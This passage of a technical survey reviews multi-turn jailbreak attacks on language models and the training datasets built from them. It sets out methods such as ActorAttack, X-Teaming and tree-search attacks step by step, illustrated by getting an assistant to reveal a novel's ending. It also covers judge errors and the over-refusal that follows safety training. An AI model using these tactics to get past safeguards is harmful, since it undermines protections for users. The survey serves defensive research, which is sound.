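When models were given their own saved conversations, replaying the user messages changed only 3.6% of results, and replaying the whole history, including the saved replies, changed none. A saved conversation therefore carries over much of the original model's result, and more of it when the saved replies are included. The table exaggerates how often this happens in general, because the researchers chose cases where the two models disagreed. But errors in opposite directions can cancel, which would explain how replay can give a reasonable average while getting many individual conversations wrong. These individual errors are a bigger problem for training than for benchmarking,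 because each training conversation has its own label or corrected reply.

A script that ignores the replies can also make a test too easy. When Chen and colleagues presented each scenario's facts through fixed templates, the pass rate rose to 43.5%. They attribute the increase to the templates stating every fact plainly, whereas the live user sometimes omitted or rephrased one.

Other studies compare fixed tests with live search, which mixes the age of the data with the effort spent on the attack. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, trained a small model to provoke failures through live interaction with each target. One task was to make the target abandon a correct answer when the user wrongly objected. Another was to make it forget a preference that the user had stated earlier. These are the shares of tests that provoked a failure, using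 the version of their method that writes two messages:

| Target | Abandons answer: fixed tests | Abandons answer: live | Forgets preference: fixed tests | Forgets preference: live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 20.6% | 35.6% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 51.6% | 40.0% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0% | 42.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0% | 43.8% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.4% | 20.6% | 5.0% | 16.2% |

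On the first task, the fixed tests found almost no failures in the four newer models, while the live method still found many. The researchers conclude that the failure pattern "has simply shifted". Results on the second task were mixed. The fixed tests did better than the live method on three of the five targets, but there were only 20 tests, so each one changes the result by five points. People had helped write those tests, which may have made up for their age. Old data can evidently remain useful when a target still has the weakness it was built to expose.

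The contrast is sharper for attacks on recent frontier models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judges ruled the result harmful. Fixed templates succeeded on 0.17% of roughly 50,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of a similar number against Fable 5. An adaptive search that used the target's responses succeeded on between 5.02% and 8.75% of attempts, depending on the model. The fixed attacks were templates for disguising a request, so the result is weak evidence about replayed conversations. It does show that a model can have a very low success rate against it on fixed attacks and still be much more vulnerable to adaptive ones.

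However, live interaction doesn't guarantee better attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes experiments in which an attacker model had ten turns and was told after each one whether it had bypassed the monitor and jailbroken the target. In the first experiments, the attacker did no better than it would have done by repeating its opening attempt ten times independently. Feedback only helps an attacker that can act on it, so a developer who runs a weak attacker model against the current target may pay for live conversations and learn little more than they would from repeated first messages.

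## Generating conversations with an attacker model and a target model

Live conversations take more resources to generate than scripts, and their usefulness as training data depends on which model replies to the attacker. The replies can come from the attacker model itself, a stand-in target (another chat model), or the model that the developer wants to defend.

| Who writes the replies | What the developer needs | What comes out | Main cost | Typical error |
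|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker model | Harmful goals and one model | Messages built around guessed replies | A few model calls per conversation, none of them to a target | The real target answers differently |
| A stand-in target | Goals, an attacker model, a judge and another chat model | Real conversations with a different model | Calls to three models at every turn | The attacks exploit weaknesses that the defended model may not share |
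| The model to be defended | Goals, an attacker model, a judge and the current version of the model | Real conversations with the right model | The same calls, many more failures if the model is robust, and a new run after retraining | Few successes, mostly on weaknesses that this attacker is good at finding |

Only the last arrangement produces on-policy data, meaning conversations whose replies come from the current target model. Replies from anywhere else are off-policy.

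### Imagined replies

*LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that can plan an entire conversation before any target replies. Its original name was ActorAttack, but Zhang and colleagues' comparison uses its later name, ActorBreaker. An "actor" is a person or thing connected to the forbidden subject. The idea comes from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who counted books and machines, as well as people, as actors in a network.

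The attacker model lists actors of six types: those that create the forbidden thing, carry it out, distribute it, receive it, make it easier or regulate it. For the novel's ending, they might include the author, a bookseller and a critic. The attacker model then plans the conversation in two steps:

1. It picks an actor and writes a chain of topics that leads from the actor to the goal. Starting from the critic, the chain might go from what the critic liked, to the scenes that divided reviewers, to why the last chapter surprised them.
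2. It writes both sides of the conversation. It writes a message, then the reply it expects, then a second message that responds to that reply, and so on for up to five messages.

Let s stand for the goal, the actor and the chain of topics together, A for the attacker model, and r̂ for an imagined reply. Then, with ~ meaning "sampled from",

qᵢ ~ A(· | s, q₁, r̂₁, …, qᵢ₋₁, r̂ᵢ₋₁)

r̂ᵢ ~ A(· | s, q₁, r̂₁, …, qᵢ₋₁, r̂ᵢ₋₁, qᵢ)

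The imagined replies give each message something to build on. Ren and colleagues expected real targets to answer similarly, because language models learn from similar text. But a real target never receives s. When the attacker model generates the assistant's answer about the critic, its input already shows that the conversation is heading for the culprit, so the imagined answer may be more convenient than the one the publisher's assistant would give.

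In an optional third step, GPT-4o checks each real reply as it arrives. If the target can't answer, perhaps because it has no information about the critic, the attacker drops the conversation and starts another. This usually happens at the first message, so it wastes few messages. If the target refuses, the software withdraws the message, as in Crescendo, and the attacker model rewrites it in milder terms. The attacker doesn't revise its messages just because a real reply differs from the imagined one. For example, if the target discusses the critic's taste in prose instead of the divisive scenes, the attacker still sends the next planned message.

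The attack succeeded on an average of 72.7% of HarmBench goals across five targets without revisions, and on 81.2% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose the most, from 65.5% to 78.5%, while GPT-4o's rose from 80.5% to 84.5%. Most successes therefore needed no feedback from the target, although the attacker had three conversations per goal. Those extra conversations matter a lot for this attack. When Zhang and colleagues reran it on GPT-4o, it succeeded on 64.8% of goals with its original budget and on 30.8% with a limit of ten exchanges and no restarts.

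### SafeMTData

Ren and colleagues used real replies to build SafeMTData, the training set they published with the attack. They took 600 harmful instructions from the circuit-breaker training data, removed overlaps with HarmBench, and ran ActorAttack against deepseek-chat, with WizardLM-2-8x22B as the attacker model. They kept only successful conversations, up to three per instruction, and replaced the first harmful reply in each with a refusal. The dataset therefore belongs to the second arrangement, with deepseek-chat as the stand-in, although the attack itself can run on imagined replies alone. The paper's main text gives the dataset's size as 1,680 conversations, while an appendix mentions collecting 1,000.

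Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on the full set cut ActorAttack's success rate from 78% to 32%. A smaller set of 500 conversations cut it to 34%, so more than tripling the data lowered the rate by two more points. The larger set also did more damage to the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The score was 77.9% before fine-tuning, 75.5% with the smaller set and 73.3% with the larger one. The extra conversations came from the same attack and the same stand-in, so they probably added little that wasn't already in the first 500.

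The multi-turn data helped circuit breakers more. ActorAttack's success rate against Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers fell from 28.0% when they were trained on single exchanges to 16.5% when the training used the multi-turn conversations.

### A stand-in target: X-Teaming

In the attack that Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, developed, the attacker reads every real reply and can change course after any of them. An attack on one goal goes like this:

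1. A planner, GPT-4o, writes 50 plans in five batches of ten. It sees earlier plans when it writes a new batch, so that it doesn't repeat itself. Each plan has a persona for the user, a situation, a general approach and an outline of the turns. The software picks ten plans at random and tries them one after another.
2. The attacker model, Qwen-2.5-32B, reads the plan, the conversation so far and the scores, and writes the next message.
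3. The target replies, and a judge, again GPT-4o, scores the reply from 1 to 5 and explains the score. A refusal or an irrelevant answer gets a 1. Full compliance gets a 5, which ends the attack.
4. If the score is at least as high as at the previous step, the attacker moves on to the next step of the plan. If the score has fallen, a language model criticizes the message in words and rewrites it, up to four times. This technique is called TextGrad, because the written criticism plays the part that a gradient plays in ordinary training. If no version recovers the earlier score, the best one stays in the history and the attacker moves on.
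5. If the plan runs out before the conversation reaches seven turns, the planner extends it. Rewritten messages count toward the seven.

Suppose that in the plan for the novel, the user poses as the host of a reading group. The assistant's answer about themes scores 2, and its answer about the sister scores 3. The host then asks what happens in the last chapter, the assistant declines, and the score falls to 1. The judge's explanation is that the assistant recognized a request for a spoiler. The rewritten message asks for discussion questions about the sister, and the assistant's questions reveal enough to score 4. The host then asks for model answers, and one of the answers names the culprit. The attack has used five of its seven turns.

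The rewriting rule compares only neighboring scores, so it treats a reply that scores lower but gives the attacker a better way to continue later in the conversation the same as a refusal.

On HarmBench, X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3% of goals with GPT-4o as the target and 85.5% with Llama-3-8B. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on SafeMTData did not make it safer against X-Teaming, which then succeeded on 91.8% of goals, whereas ActorAttack succeeded on only 21.4%.

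Rahman and colleagues used the same fine-tuned model to test which parts of the attack mattered. With ten plans and no rewriting, the attack succeeded on 70.7% of a small validation set. Allowing one rewrite per message raised this to 92.7% and two raised it to 97.6%, but three or four lowered it to 90.2%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 41 goals, so the apparent decline would be only three goals, which is less convincing than the nine-goal gain from the first rewrite. Raising the turn limit from two to eight, again without rewriting, increased the success rate from 19.5% to 92.7%.

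The compute needed to generate a successful attack depends mostly on how many plans fail first. A successful attack took about four turns on most targets, but the attacker needed an average of 1.34 plans to succeed against DeepSeek V3 and 11.0 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which the researchers let it try all 50 plans.

### XGuard-Train

Rahman and colleagues then used X-Teaming to produce a training set, XGuard-Train. They sampled 10,000 harmful behaviors in 13 risk categories from WildJailbreak, an existing collection, and the planner wrote two to five plans for each. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 served as stand-in targets. The training set has 30,695 conversations with an average of 5.1 turns, in which refusals replace the harmful replies that ended successful attacks.

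The finished conversations contain about 157,000 turns. At one call each to the attacker, the target and the judge per turn, they required about 470,000 model calls, not counting planning, rewriting and any discarded runs. A developer with a new product could not easily generate this much data, which is a good argument for sharing such datasets. The drawback is that everyone who downloads this one gets replies from three models that are now old.

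Three stand-ins for the target model at least give more varied replies than one. The choice of stand-in also depends on the defense. Building a monitor requires many conversations that reach a harmful reply, so a stand-in that complies readily can be more useful than a realistic one. Conf-Guard, a method for setting a monitor's threshold, uses such a stand-in.

### What the two datasets did for the models trained on them

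To compare the datasets, the researchers fine-tuned two small models on Tulu-Mix, a collection of general instructions, either alone or with one of the attack datasets added. From XGuard-Train they used a subset of about 14,000 conversations. These are the success rates of the two attacks afterward:

| Model | Attack data added | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 44.0% | 80.5% |
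| Llama-3.1-8B | SafeMTData | 8.9% | 93.7% (stronger setting) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | XGuard-Train | 18.9% | 52.2% (stronger setting) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 21.4% | 79.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SafeMTData | 8.8% | 77.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | XGuard-Train | 18.2% | 40.9% |

In X-Teaming's Llama results, the 80.5% for the model without attack data was measured in the ordinary setting, while the 93.7% for the model trained on SafeMTData was measured in a stronger setting, where the attacker had 50 plans, five rewrites per message and ten turns. The rise is therefore not evidence that SafeMTData made the model worse.

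The paper's text also differs from its table, giving X-Teaming a lower success rate of 49.1% with SafeMTData and 22.6% with XGuard-Train. The introduction's claim of a 28.3% improvement follows from these lower numbers. They may be results from the ordinary setting that stayed in the text after the researchers ran the stronger attack. If so, they are the right figures to compare with 80.5%, and both datasets helped. XGuard-Train defends better than SafeMTData against X-Teaming on either set of numbers, but anyone citing the comparison should first check the latest version of the paper.

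In the Qwen rows, which have no mismatch in settings, each dataset protected the model mainly against the attack that had generated it. SafeMTData, which came from ActorAttack, cut ActorAttack's success rate by 12.6 points and X-Teaming's by 1.8. XGuard-Train, which came from X-Teaming, cut X-Teaming's success rate by 38.3 points and ActorAttack's by 3.2. The pattern is weaker on Llama, where XGuard-Train also cut ActorAttack's success rate by more than half.

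Rahman and colleagues say that SafeMTData probably leads to overfitting on ActorAttack. That seems right, but they also tested their own dataset, XGuard-Train, on the attack that produced it. That attack, X-Teaming, makes up half of the average on which they rank XGuard-Train first. If they had tested only with ActorAttack, SafeMTData would have ranked first. XGuard-Train's subset is also more than eight times as large as SafeMTData, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the variety of its attacks from the effect of their number. Ren and colleagues gained little from tripling their data, which suggests that variety mattered more, though they were adding conversations from a single attack.

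A fairer test uses attacks that played no part in making the data. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), whose team shares several members with SafeMTData's, fine-tuned three models on SafeMTData and tested them against two such attacks, Crescendo and RedQueen. RedQueen inserts harmful goals into prewritten dialogue templates. On Llama-3-8B, success rates fell from 34% to 8% for Crescendo and from 25% to 0.5% for RedQueen. They also fell by more than half on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning on SafeMTData evidently improves resistance to attacks other than ActorAttack.

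The training partly teaches the model to refuse more requests of every kind. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious, Llama-3-8B's false refusal rate rose from 13.7% to 57.3%. On three similar sets, it rose from 7–9% to 22–42%. Lu and colleagues argue that such frequent false refusals make the attack success rate unreliable.

Indiscriminate refusal could also explain why SafeMTData works against Crescendo but hardly at all against X-Teaming. A model that refuses at the first sign of risk will stop an attacker with few alternatives. X-Teaming's attacker has ten plans and rewrites a message whenever the score drops, so it can respond to a refusal by changing the wording. In the novel example, the assistant has learned to be wary of requests for a last chapter, so the attacker asks for discussion questions instead.

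### Searching for attacks on the model to be defended

In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama-3-8B and then trained it on the results. Their attacker can bring up related people and topics, break the goal into smaller questions, or set up a scenario in which the question would seem legitimate. A program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from board-game software, to choose which of these to try next.

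Each node of the tree is a conversation so far, and each branch is a move. The program repeatedly walks down the tree, plays a conversation out from where it ends up, and records whether it succeeded. At a node c, it picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(c, a) / N(c, a) + λ √( ln N(c) / N(c, a) )

Q is the number of successes after this move, N(c, a) is the number of times the program has tried it, and N(c) is the number of visits to the node. The first term favors moves that have worked, the second favors moves the program has rarely tried, and λ sets the balance between them.

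As an invented example, suppose that 16 conversations about the novel have produced these results, and that λ is 1:

| Opening move | Tries | Successes | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the characters | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Ask about the author's life | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Pose as a reading-group host | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The program tries the reading group next, even though it failed on its only try so far, because one try is weak evidence. If the reading group keeps failing, its total will drop and the program will return to the other moves. An attacker model without such a rule tends to repeat the moves it produces most easily.

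To measure progress, the software asks the target the original harmful question after each reply, with the conversation so far as context, but doesn't add this exchange to the conversation. GPT-4o rates the answer's safety from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 counts as a success. In the novel example, the software would ask who the culprit is after every friendly exchange and check whether the assistant reveals it. This gives frequent feedback, but it also means that every successful conversation ends with a blunt question. The data would not include a user who approached the ending indirectly, asking only how the last chapter resolves the theme of loyalty.

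Because the program returns to the same node many times, it can estimate how dangerous an early turn is. If 7 of 10 continuations from the remark about the sister end in a leak, that remark has a risk of 0.7, although it breaks no rule by itself. Yan and colleagues add such turns to the training data along with the successful endings, and pair each reply with a safer version. (They give the cutoff for a risky turn as 5. A share of successes can't exceed 1, so that number must belong to some other scale.)

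After training, the search succeeded on 1.5% of HarmBench goals against Llama-3-8B, down from 36%. Ordinary preference training, which raises the probability of the safer reply relative to the unsafe one, reduced the rate to 3.5%. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 14% to 1%, compared with 4% for ordinary preference training, although ActorAttack was not used to generate this data. The test appears to use 200 goals, so the two kinds of training differ by four goals for the search and six for ActorAttack. The drop from 36% is much larger than either difference, but the researchers ran their search on the model only once before training, with the limits of a single round.

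The attacker model's ability also mattered. Replacing a 30-billion-parameter attacker with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the search's success rate on another benchmark from 22.2% to 15.4%. Both were "uncensored" models, tuned not to refuse. Ordinary chat models often refuse to write attacks, which is a practical problem in all three arrangements.

The paper reports an average of 12 model calls per successful attack on Llama-3-8B and 26 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These averages can't include the calls made in failed attacks. The search failed on 94% of goals with Claude, so even five calls per failed goal would come to about 78 calls per success.

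### Covering more goals

A search can explore one goal thoroughly and still leave the dataset with too few goals. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, worked on that problem. They gathered harmful goals from 14 existing datasets and filtered out near-duplicates and harmless entries, which left 3,010. They then trained attacker models in rounds. In each round, the attacker models write a sequence of two to six messages for every goal that still lacks a successful attack. The software sends each sequence to several targets, judges score the replies, and the sequence goes one of three ways:

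- If it works on most combinations of target and judge and still matches the goal, it joins the dataset.
- If it works on some combinations and fails on others, another model rewrites it, and it gets a second chance.
- Otherwise, the software discards it.

The attacker models then train on the enlarged dataset and start the next round. Goals leave the pool once an attack on them works, so later rounds focus more on goals that no attack has achieved yet. The finished dataset has 10,389 attacks on 2,665 distinct goals. Among the other multi-turn datasets in the paper's comparison, the one with the most distinct goals has 1,078.

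The second route uses a measure called "uncertainty", which is the standard deviation of the verdicts. Because every verdict is 0 or 1, it equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of combinations that succeed. It therefore depends only on the success rate and is highest when half of the combinations succeed. So the rewriter gets the attacks that fell short but came close, which is still sensible because they need the least work.

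Song and colleagues built MultiBreak as a benchmark, and its messages don't depend on the target model's replies. For defensive training, it would be most useful as a source of goals and opening messages for an attacker model that does respond to the target. Training on the scripts alone would cover a wide range of subjects but provide no examples of an attacker reacting to replies.

### When the judge is wrong

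Published success rates for ActorAttack against Llama-3-8B include 79% (Ren and colleagues), 58.5% (Lu and colleagues) and 14% (Yan and colleagues). The three teams used different budgets and attacker models, but the choice of judge also explains part of such gaps. When Zhang and colleagues kept the attacks the same but required three judges to agree, ActorAttack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 64.8% to 43.4%, and X-Teaming's fell from 87.9% to 72.6%.

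Song and colleagues found a wider spread when four judges scored their attacks on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The success rate was 83.3% with Llama Guard, 73.5% with Qwen3Guard, 43.9% with gpt-oss-safeguard and 26.6% with GPT-4o-mini. They also had people label a sample of the replies. Llama Guard's labels matched theirs 77.2% of the time, but it flagged 60% of the replies that people considered harmless. GPT-4o-mini flagged none of those, but its labels matched only 13.4% of the time because it missed nearly all the harmful ones. On replies from GPT-4.1-mini, its labels matched people's 91.3% of the time. A judge validated on one target may therefore be unreliable on another.

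Other teams report better agreement. Yan and colleagues' judge matched human labels on 88.8% of 500 replies, although they chose its cutoff using the same 500, which inflates the figure a little. Ren and colleagues compared overall attack success rates, with ten annotators voting on each case. On one target, the rate was 88% according to the annotators and 82% according to GPT-4o. On another, it was 70% and 74%. Totals this close can still hide many wrong labels, since missed leaks and false alarms cancel out.

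For training data, a judge's false alarm rate matters most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies. In 1,000 conversations with a weak assistant that leaks the ending 80% of the time, the judge flags 720 real leaks and 10 harmless conversations. With a strong assistant that leaks 2% of the time, it flags 18 real leaks and 49 harmless conversations. Nearly three quarters of the conversations flagged for the strong assistant are ordinary chats about a novel, and training the assistant to refuse in them would make it worse. A judge that was accurate enough for the stand-in models of 2025 may raise far too many false alarms for a current model.

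Search adds to the problem because it gives the judge more chances to score a reply wrongly. Ten plans of seven turns produce up to 70 scored replies. If the judge wrongly gives a 5 to 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, then about half of all goals will be marked as successes even if the target never leaks anything. The attacker also rewrites its messages to raise the judge's score, so it will tend to elicit replies that the judge overrates. Having a second judge or a person check the final replies takes little work compared with the search.

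### What is lost by keeping only successes

A developer who keeps only the successful attacks, as Ren and colleagues did for SafeMTData, discards the conversations in which the assistant resisted. Suppose the attacker asks about the last chapter, the assistant declines, and the attacker gives up after three more attempts. That conversation contains four good replies under pressure, possibly in the defended model's own words. Without such examples, the assistant trains mostly on conversations in which it has helped for several turns and must suddenly stop. It gets little practice at continuing to refuse after it has already refused once.

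Keeping only successful attacks also changes the mix of targets and goals. The shares of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 would barely have changed, because X-Teaming succeeded against each of them on at least 87% of HarmBench goals. But if attacks succeeded 90% of the time against a weak stand-in and 5% of the time against a strong one, about 95% of the successes would come from the weak model after equal numbers of attacks. The developer would discard nearly all the conversations it had paid to generate with the strong model. Hard goals are lost in the same way. MultiBreak's procedure gives them extra rounds, but a goal that no attack achieves still drops out of the finished set.

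Failed attacks need sorting. Some are near misses, in which the target hinted at the answer or refused only at the last moment. Others failed because the attacker drifted off topic, and these are really harmless conversations. A binary verdict doesn't distinguish the two, but scores for every turn, like X-Teaming's, can. The success shares from a tree search also show which early replies tend to lead to successful attacks. Saving every rollout with its scores, including the refused and rewritten messages, is an easy precaution because the model calls have already been made.

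## Recorded red-team transcripts

Human attackers behave differently from attacker models. They misspell words, change the subject, and pretend to give up before asking again in another form. A recorded transcript, a saved conversation from an earlier attack, preserves this behavior when the attacker was a person. It also fixes the chat model's replies, which come from one model at one date.

### Crowdworkers and early chatbots

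In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers try to goad a bot into saying something offensive. They collected 5,784 conversations of about 14 messages each, half from the person and half from the bot. The worker rated each bot reply during the conversation, and at least three other people later labeled each message. The conversations ran to a set length whether or not the attack was working, so they include many failed attacks and many workers who kept trying.

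The workers had more success later in a conversation. The odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each message, or more than fivefold between the bot's first reply and its last. In an earlier, longer version of the paper, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), the researchers took this as a sign that workers were finding the weak points of the particular bot they were talking to. In the published version, they write only that it "might reflect" this. The cautious wording is better because the workers' own messages also became more offensive as conversations went on, and the bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages but only 12.9% of inoffensive ones.

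The researchers then trained a classifier on the logs to recognize offensive messages. On held-out conversations from the same collection, it reached an F1 score of 80.8 (F1 combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flagged messages that are offensive). The best classifier trained without the logs reached 61.5. A version trained on the logged messages without the preceding conversation still reached 78.3, so most of the gain came from the adversarial messages themselves. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) observed in *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation* that many turns in the collection have little to do with what came before, which probably explains why the context added little.

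The classifier served as a filter on BlenderBot, the study's main chatbot, making it change the subject whenever the user's message or the bot's reply was flagged. On 180 saved adversarial conversations, the filter raised the share of safe replies from 55% to 94.4%. A filter trained without the logs reached 87.2%, or 13 fewer safe replies. The new filter also changed the subject less often in ordinary chats, in 0.3% of replies instead of 2.6%.

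The logs clearly helped the bot they came from. It is less clear whether they would have helped an unrelated bot, since about 97% of the bot replies that the researchers break down by model came from versions of BlenderBot. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also studied transfer between bots, but for attacks rather than defenses. They took 38,472 human messages from the collection without the surrounding conversation and sampled ten replies to each from BlenderBot, DialoGPT and Plato2, which was not used in the collection. For about 37% of the messages, automatic classifiers judged at least half of the replies from each of the three bots unsafe. A recorded message can evidently draw unsafe replies from a bot that its author never talked to, at least if the message makes sense on its own and the bot is as weak as these were.

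### Anthropic's 2022 transcripts

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) report a much larger collection in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. At Anthropic, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, mostly in conversations of one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave the attacker two chances per message and the researchers a labeled pair of replies.

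The researchers used the pairs to train preference models, which score how harmless a reply is. All the pairs for this came from attacks on one 52-billion-parameter model, which was prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless but not trained against attacks. They built preference models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and matched each with a chat model of the same size. In one defense, the chat model wrote 16 replies and the worker saw only the two that scored as least harmful. In another, they used reinforcement learning to train the chat model to write replies that scored well.

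Workers attacked the defended models live, without knowing which one they were talking to. The models that chose among 16 replies were the hardest to attack at every size, so logs from the 52-billion-parameter model helped defend two smaller ones. This shows that the data transferred between models, though these models were closely related. The models that chose among replies also tended to be harmless by being evasive, so some of the gain probably made them less useful. The models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got bigger.

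The prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior had seemed surprisingly effective as a defense in earlier tests on a fixed set of prompts, but it made no discernible difference in live attacks, where people could respond to the model. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than the live attacks.

Human transcripts have their own defects. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks. Anthropic paid most workers $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, which rewards speed, and some workers repeatedly reused one fill-in-the-blank request for insults. The released data doesn't include successful attacks that Anthropic's staff found, such as asking the model to play a malicious character. The labels are also unreliable. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 attacks for success, their agreement with one another and the original attacker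 was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reducing the ratings to a yes or no raised it to 0.49.

### Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, used more skilled attackers for *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Most of these attackers had tested at least three frontier models before release. Their successful attacks make up the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) dataset.

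Each attacker had a chat window, one harmful request from HarmBench and at most 30 minutes. If the attack only partly succeeded, a second person started from scratch without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer checked every attack that the attacker rated fully successful, and if the reviewer rejected it, another attacker tried the same request. GPT-4o made the final check.

The targets were four defended versions of Llama-3-8B. Against one of them, Cygnet, people succeeded on 70.4% of 240 requests, although its developers had reported a 0% success rate for every automated attack they tried. Against the other three, people's success rates were 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate for six automated attacks, even though that rate counted a request as a success if any of the six worked. All six automated attacks used a single turn, so the comparison doesn't show that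 people are better than machines at multi-turn attacks. The researchers left out Crescendo, whose code was not yet available. Of the successful human attacks on these requests, 91.6% needed more than one turn.

The team also attacked a model whose developers had used "unlearning" to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Without biosecurity training, the attackers struggled to make progress in 30 minutes, so the researchers lifted the time limit and stopped after 240 hours in total. The human attackers still did 25.6 points better than the six automated attacks combined.

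MHJ contains 537 conversations with 2,912 user messages, or about 5.4 per conversation. The average successful attack on a HarmBench request took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes, depending on the defense, so the dataset represents well over 100 hours of skilled work before counting failures and reviews. Each entry also records the time taken, the model's temperature setting (how random its replies were), the attacker's comments on why they designed the attack that way, and the main tactic. The tactics come from a list of seven that Scale AI had built up over dozens of commercial projects. Applied to the novel, they might look like this:

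| Tactic | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks who the culprit is |
| Echoing | States that the sister did it and asks the assistant to confirm or expand on that |
| Hidden intention streamline | Moves from themes to characters to the last chapter |
| Injection | Supplies an unfinished sentence about the culprit for the assistant to complete |
| Obfuscation | Buries the question among symbols or unrelated text |
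| Output format | Asks for the plot as a table with a row for the last chapter |
| Request framing | Claims to be an editor with an urgent deadline |

Of these seven tactics, only the third, which is closest to Crescendo, requires several turns. The others can appear in a single message, although people often combined tactics and each entry names only the dominant one. Attacker models can use all seven, but the comments are unusual because they record what a person was trying to do at the time.

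Scale AI removed all model replies from the public release. It kept the system and user messages, but dropped many of the requests about biological, chemical and computer security. It did so to reduce the risk of spreading sensitive information, and worked with lawyers to comply with US export controls. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) describes each of the release's 537 entries as a sequence of user messages tied to a harmful behavior or tactic.

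The attackers wrote MHJ's messages while chatting with a live model, so some of the messages respond to replies that nobody outside the project can read. Without those replies, MHJ is easy to mistake for a set of scripts, and at least one later paper wrongly describes its messages as "pre-written".

### Reusing a recording with a new model

Suppose a tester attacked last year's version of the publisher's assistant for the novel. The tester asked about themes, then about characters, and the assistant hinted that the sister was hiding something. When the tester asked outright whether the sister did it, the assistant refused to answer. The tester apologized and asked how the last chapter dealt with what the assistant had said about her, and the assistant gave away the ending. The publisher now has a new assistant and wants to use this transcript to defend it.

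The publisher could keep the old replies, cut the transcript just before the leak, and train the new assistant to decline at that point. The conversation stays coherent, and the tester's apology still follows a refusal. But the new assistant still isn't trained to withhold the hint, and if it would never have given the hint, the training covers a situation that this attacker can't create.

Keeping the replies makes more sense for a monitor. The label "stop" describes a particular text, so it stays correct whichever model wrote the text, as long as the text is unchanged. The monitor may still learn the old assistant's habits along with the attack. If that assistant always apologized before leaking something, the monitor could treat an apology as a warning sign. This option isn't available for MHJ because the replies are gone.

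Xu and colleagues tested models on 180 recorded conversations, keeping the old replies and having each model write only the final one. They drew the conversations from several bots so that the test wouldn't favor attacks on any one of them. Every model faced the same text, regardless of how skilled the people who wrote it were. This works for comparing models, but it can't show whether a person talking to the tested model would have reached the same point in the conversation.

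The alternative is to replay the transcript, sending the tester's messages in order and collecting new replies. All the replies are then on-policy, but the new assistant might answer the second message by discussing the narrator's employer. When the tester asks in the fourth message what the last chapter does with "what you said about her", the assistant would ask who "her" refers to. A judge would record that nothing leaked, and the defense would get credit even though the attack failed because of a misunderstanding.

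Replay can also make the original labels wrong. If the new assistant reveals nothing, a "stop" label after the fourth message may no longer be right, so someone has to judge the conversation again. If each new reply leaves the next message sensible 80% of the time, as assumed earlier for illustration, an MHJ conversation of average length would stay coherent to the end about 37% of the time.

Some recorded attacks still work without the original replies because they barely depend on them. *M2S* (2025) combined the user messages of recorded attacks into a single structured message, which succeeded more often than the original multi-turn attacks. The new format may itself have helped get past the safeguards, so this result doesn't prove that the original order and replies were irrelevant. Relevant follow-ups are harder to write without seeing the replies. For *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025),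 researchers could sample thousands of unrelated second questions from an existing set, but they found relevant ones difficult to design because these ideally depend on the model's first answer.

The publisher's remaining option is to give an attacker model the transcript up to the hint about the sister and have it write the attacker's messages from there, so it can respond to whatever the new assistant does. Crowdworkers did something similar by hand for *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019). They read the start of a recorded chat and continued it with offensive messages that they hoped a classifier would miss, producing 3,000 examples.

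The results depend on where the transcript stops and the attacker model takes over. If the publisher cuts it after the first message, almost everything that follows is ordinary generated data with the attacker model's usual tactics, while a cut after the fourth leaves little for the attacker model to do. The tester's apology, the clever part of the attack, comes after the most natural place to cut, and an attacker model may never generate it. The assistant's replies in the opening are also a problem, because the old ones put the new assistant in a position it might not have reached, and new ones may not fit the tester's next message.

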